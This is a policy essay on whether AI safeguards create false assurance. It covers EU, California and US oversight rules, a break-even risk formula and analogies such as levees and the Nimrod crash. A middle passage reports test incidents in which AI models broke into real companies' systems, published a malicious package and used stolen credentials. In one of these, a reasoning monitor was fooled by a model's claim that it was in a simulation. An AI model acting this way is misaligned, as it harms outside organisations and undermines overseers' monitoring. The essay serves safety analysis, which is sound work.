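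Law can give reviewers access that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, and the European Union has gone furthest in this. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but offers developers a way to comply with the binding AI Act, according to the drafting chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. The European Commission reports that most relevant developers have signed. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

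The code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Axios describes testers as overstretched, so the second exemption could become a common excuse. A reviewer should ask whether the developer used an exemption and, if it says it couldn't find an evaluator, how hard it looked.

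Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power to test a model matters most here, because it lets an official body check a developer's figures rather than just read them. Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A report filed after two days would come too late to stop an attack that takes 13 hours, but it may help others prevent the next one.

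California relies more on disclosure. Its 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require outside testing, so a company can comply by disclosing that nobody outside tested the model. The law's future is also uncertain, because a draft federal bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026.

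At the federal level, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. It sets no expectation that developers publish anything, and its test doesn't cover biological weapons or a model acting against its developer's intentions.

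The government has kept the details of the scheme secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the evidence, while government agencies still make the final decision. This would take somewhat longer, but it would preserve secrecy where justified.

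The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites the June order that took Anthropic's newest models offline and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6. Companies probably do feel pressured, but government approval is poor evidence for an outside reviewer, who can't see what officials tested or what they found.

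The government now publishes less evidence about AI models. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports. By November, staff of the renamed centre were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A hospital or bank deciding whether to use a new model in 2026 therefore has to rely mostly on what the developer publishes and on a few outside tests. It can at least require access to drill results and combined tests in its contract.

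## Whether safeguards create false assurance

Customers who can't check a safeguard still have to decide how much to trust it. If they trust it too much, they may use a model in ways they would otherwise have avoided, and the extra use may cause more harm than the safeguard prevents. Developers and governments can make the same mistake. Such false assurance could raise the total risk by four routes:

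- Developers release a stronger model, or release it sooner, because they count on the safeguards to contain it.
- Users hand over more authority, for example by letting an agent run commands without asking them first.
- Governments and the public demand less, because the companies seem to have the danger under control.
- One trusted safeguard becomes the reason to remove others.

Any of these can be a reasonable response to a good safeguard. A bank with a stronger vault can sensibly keep more money in it, and developers often build safeguards to make wider use possible. Classifiers, for example, let Anthropic sell Fable 5 to the public two months after it had held back Mythos Preview. The response becomes a problem when exposure grows by more than the protection justifies.

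### A break-even test

Suppose safeguards cut the harm per use by a fraction $r$, and confidence in them multiplies exposure by $m$. If harm is proportional to exposure, then

$$\frac{\text{risk with safeguards}}{\text{risk without safeguards}} = m(1-r)$$

Total risk rises when $m(1-r)$ is greater than 1, which happens when exposure grows by a factor of more than $1/(1-r)$.

| Share of harm per use prevented | Largest increase in exposure that adds no risk | Risk if exposure triples, compared with no safeguards |
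|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 150% |
| 80% | 5 times | 60% |
| 90% | 10 times | 30% |
| 99% | 100 times | 3% |

If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm per use, tripling exposure leaves risk at 30% of its original level, but multiplying exposure by twelve raises it to 120%. Exposure includes the model's abilities and permissions as well as the number of uses, so it would grow twelvefold with twice as many users, three times as many permissions and a model that is twice as dangerous, even though none of those steps looks reckless by itself.

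When safeguards are very effective, small errors in estimating $r$ have large consequences. If a company believes that $r$ is 0.99 but it is really 0.8, exposure can grow only 5-fold, not the 100-fold the company expects, before risk exceeds its original level. A company that let exposure grow 20-fold would expect a fifth of the original risk but get four times the original risk.

The value of $r$ must also be specific to the harm in question. Suppose a developer's safeguards prevent 99% of fraud but only 20% of attacks that kill people, and exposure triples because of the good record on fraud. Fraud falls to 3% of its original level, while deadly attacks rise to 240% of theirs. This is how false assurance is most likely to increase irreversible harm. People learn to trust safeguards by watching them work against frequent harms, and then rely on them against rare ones.

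$m$ should include only the growth in use that confidence in the safeguards causes. If use would have tripled anyway, the safeguards did not cause that growth. If the developer would not have released the model without safeguards, exposure without them is zero and the ratio can't be calculated, so the baseline has to be no deployment.

If the result is above 1, nobody can defend the deployment by claiming that the safeguards lowered the risk. The deployment may still be worthwhile, since wider use also brings more benefits.

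### Drivers, floodplains and an aircraft

Before Sagan warned of overcompensation, economists had studied it in road safety, where they call it risk compensation. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) examined the safety devices that US law required in new cars from the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman estimated how death rates depended on factors such as income, speed and alcohol before regulation, then predicted what later death rates would have been without the rules. Actual death rates were about as high as he predicted. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, which is consistent with drivers becoming less careful. This shift appeared in national data over time, but not when he compared states.

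A small amount of compensation would be enough to produce this result. If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, then $r$ is about 0.17, and a 20% increase in dangerous driving cancels the benefit.

Later studies of seat belts mostly contradicted Peltzman. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used records of belt use in every US state between 1983 and 1997. States introduced their laws at different times, so Cohen and Einav could separate the effect of belts from national trends. If belted drivers were more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose, but the study found no significant increase in these deaths. Total deaths fell, although by less than the government had estimated.

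An experiment suggests why the studies might disagree. Streff and Geller (1988) had 56 people drive a go-kart around a track for *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*. Those who wore a belt drove no faster than those who didn't. But people who first drove without a belt and then put one on sped up more than those whose protection didn't change. People may take more risks when they notice that their protection has increased, in which case the extra risk-taking would be greatest just after a company announces a new safeguard.

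Drivers who wear seat belts also have little room to take more risk. They may drive 10% faster, but an AI company that adds safeguards can give its model to fifty times as many people within a week. The evidence on seat belts is therefore more reassuring about individual users than about developers.

Levees are a closer comparison for developers, because people's response to them can be large and hard to reverse. Once a levee keeps out ordinary floods, people build houses behind it, and a flood that overtops it does more damage than it would have done to empty fields. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared the growth of towns on US floodplains before and after levee construction. Growth on the floodplains sped up by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The levees probably caused only part of the 62%, because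 growth also sped up in the surrounding counties and places that are already growing are more likely to get a levee.

Even if levees caused all of the increase in exposure, exposure would be at most 1.62 times what it would otherwise have been. A levee that prevents more than about 38% of the damage per house would therefore still reduce total damage. Most levees probably prevent more than that in ordinary floods. But when a flood is high enough to overtop the levee, the levee prevents almost none of the damage, so every additional house adds to the loss.

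People behind a levee may also prepare less for floods. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous et al., 2020) compared areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh with different levels of protection. The better-protected areas had grown more in population and had higher death rates in the 2017 floods. The study compared only a few areas, so other differences between them could explain this.

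People who wrongly believe a system is safe can also do a poor job of assessing it. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the defence ministry had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part as complete, although it had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified".

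Thirty years without such a fire was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. With no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only an even chance of another thirty years without one. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of setting out to confirm safety.

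### Tests that relied on isolation

In AI, the clearest example of people removing safeguards because they trusted another one comes from Anthropic's own tests. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

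All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, and ran them without the cyber safeguards its customers get, to measure their full ability. That is a sensible way to test a model in a sealed environment, but this environment had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about.

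In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that programmers install software from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

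The earliest incident in the first report dated from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped.

A simple calculation illustrates how trusting the isolation increased the risk. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of tests, and the customer safeguards would stop 90% of the attacks that then become possible. With both in place, an attack can get through in 0.1% of tests. Without the customer safeguards, one can get through in 1%, ten times as often. But a developer that believes isolation never fails will calculate a risk of zero in both cases, and so see no added risk in switching the customer safeguards off.

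Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also too confident. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and reports that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

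Anthropic then checked which of its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New real-time monitors that can block actions caught them reliably, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked two of the three.

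A result of two out of three can't justify giving a coding agent more authority. With only three cases, the true share, $r$, could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so the tolerable increase in exposure could be anywhere from 1.1 times to about 100 times. Someone who takes $r$ to be 0.67 might conclude that exposure can triple, but three cases are too few to support that.

These incidents show that misplaced trust in one safeguard can lead a careful company to drop others. They are weaker evidence that this raises the total risk by much. Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. Overconfidence in network isolation was also not the only problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online,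 using internet access the testers had given it on purpose.

Anthropic responded by adding safeguards that don't depend on isolation. Fortune (2026) reported that a new system scans a model's actions as it works, stops the task if the model seems to be trying to escape, and alerts a person. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

### Restraint that outsiders can't check

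Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, she objected that the company had not compared the model with existing security tools or published how often it reports flaws that aren't there. In comments published by the institute, she argued that the restriction supported Anthropic's "safety first" image while it "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". If she is right, a company can earn public trust for protecting people from a danger that nobody else can measure, and governments may then see less need to act.

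Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly noted that outside reviewers had largely agreed with the model's severity ratings, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms it had produced before the company chose which findings to show. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted alongside Khlaaf, disagreed that the restriction was theatre and thought the claims were substantial.

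The AI Security Institute's hacking tests and the later checks on Glasswing's findings answered part of Khlaaf's complaint. Outsiders can therefore evaluate a model under restricted release, but the developer decides which outsiders do so. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, which worried British officials.

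A safeguard can also interfere with measurement. Fable 5 hands some requests to an older model, so a tester can't easily tell which model produced an answer. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. On one programming benchmark, it handed over to the older model 100% of the time. Such a test is fair for customers because it measures the product as sold, but the safeguard is a serious obstacle to finding out how dangerous the model would be if the safeguard failed. That requires access to the model without the safeguard.

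### Promises that sounded firmer than they were

Critics make a related objection to company safety policies, which are promises about safeguards that don't exist yet. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest such policy for advanced AI. In it, Anthropic listed levels of ability and the protections each would require, and committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

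Anthropic (2026) turned much of what it had promised into recommendations for the whole industry. It explained that it had found it hard to establish whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In exchange, it introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

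In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the old promise had always been weaker than it looked, because the exception for laxer competitors was in a footnote. Many people read the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so for more than two years part of the public was relying on a pause that the company could have avoided.

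The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underrate its models, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause. A strict promise can therefore produce false assurance if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. But on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. Anthropic also never lowered the protections it already had. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it remains free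 to pause, and later allowed the trust that helps govern it to request outside reviews.

Khlaaf was harsher, describing the change in an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety". She also complained that the company's policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of ordinary present harms. That second complaint is fair as a criticism of priorities, but it isn't relevant to whether the policies reduce irreversible harm.

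In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the main problem is that companies choose their own limits. Food and drug makers can't be the only judges of whether their products are safe, and the researchers see no reason to treat AI companies differently. A limit set by outsiders would help prevent false assurance, because they would gain nothing from a generous estimate of $r$.

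But outside auditors may not be enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule under which a company must halt development until auditors accept its safety case. Westover expects the rule to fail because nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, and the pressure to approve would be strong. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The Nimrod is a good precedent for this worry.

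Westover would prefer limits that work even if everyone misjudges the safeguards, such as a rule that companies can't use a model for AI research until it is six months old. But this rule would delay safe models as much as dangerous ones. He also points out that a ban on risky deployments could create another kind of false assurance, because the public sees less of what the most capable models can do if they stay inside the companies.

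The record is mixed on whether voluntary safeguards make governments demand less. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such policies. Lawmakers evidently used the companies' practices as a model. If no company had offered a policy to copy, lawmakers might have demanded more or done nothing, and there is no way to observe which.

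Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company's example improves the whole industry. He argues that in this "Race to the Top", competitors copy good practices, partly to attract staff, so the total risk is lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. It still grants that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems.

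The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has. If Anthropic's example led the industry to prevent 70% of harm instead of 50%, harm per use would fall by 40%. The company would still have increased the total risk if it had also caused use to grow to more than about 1.7 times its earlier level.

### Safeguards as a cause of delay

Safeguards can also slow a developer down, because testing them may reveal that they aren't good enough. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes both statements in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

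The six-week delay in the headline is the separate postponement of training for Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that he considers six weeks substantial, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller research projects continued and will recover part of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report.

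Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described pauses in some training and in hacking tests after the incidents. In April the company had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because, as Gizmodo quotes it, "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Anthropic was applying something like the break-even test to its own systems and acting on the result.

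These cases suggest that safeguards don't always speed up release, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which set the standard for its classifiers and judged that they had failed it. It hasn't given outsiders the figures to judge how large the shortfall was, or whether the classifiers will be good enough when the pause ends.

It is also unclear how much a delay costs a company, and therefore how willing other companies will be to delay their own releases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. Many things can move a share price in one morning, but investors at least did not punish the company for the delay.

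Whether the paused release counts for or against safeguards depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have launched the models on schedule, the safeguards reduced exposure. If it would have kept the models from the public indefinitely, as it seemed prepared to do with Mythos Preview, the classifiers will eventually increase exposure by making a release possible. In that case, the safeguards' value depends mainly on how much harm the finished classifiers prevent.

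### What would show which effect is larger

People may stay confident in a model after its safeguards are removed, because they also trust it for being useful, because others use it, or because nothing has gone wrong so far, as with the Nimrod. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the harm per use and use has tripled, which leaves 30% of the original risk. If the developer then removes the safeguards but customers keep using the model as much as before, the risk rises to three times the original. False assurance is therefore a stronger reason to correct people's beliefs about a safeguard than to remove it.

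Honest measurement would do this best, and it has to include serious attempts to break the safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of having an automated system that could find at least as many ways past the company's biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with the participants on bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. A stronger attacker gives a lower but more accurate estimate of $r$. The weakness is again that Anthropic both set the goal and assessed the result, so a reviewer should ask to see what the system found.

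The test needs $m$ as well as an accurate $r$. To measure how users respond, a developer could introduce a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its customers and record how many permissions customers give their agents, how often they check the work, and which tasks they delegate. For dangerous functions, where it would be wrong to leave half the customers unprotected, the developer could give everyone the safeguard but tell only half of them how often it fails. If the informed half grant fewer permissions, the difference is a direct estimate of how much false assurance adds to exposure.

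Suppose 10% of customers without the safeguard let an agent change files on their main systems, and 30% of customers with it do. If this is the only change in exposure, $m$ is 3, and the safeguard has to prevent more than two thirds of the harm per use to reduce the total. If tests show that it prevents between 60% and 90% of that harm, the total risk could be from 120% to 30% of what it would have been without the safeguard. The developer would then know it needs a better estimate of $r$ before advertising the safeguard.

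Developers' own decisions are harder to randomise, but they can be recorded. Before testing its safeguards, a company could write down whether and when it would release the model if the results were good, middling or poor. Over several releases, an auditor could count how often the results delayed a launch and how often they brought one forward or made it possible. The company could also log every safeguard that staff switched off, and why. If they did so because they were relying on another safeguard, such as isolation, the auditor could check how often that other safeguard later turned out to be faulty.

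No comparable experiment exists for governments and the public. The best evidence would come from comparing what regulators ask for before and after companies publish new policies, though other events would also influence the regulators. The rarest harms will be missing from all of these records, so a reviewer would have to count near misses, such as an agent that reached a real system and stopped, and check whether they become more common as people's confidence grows.
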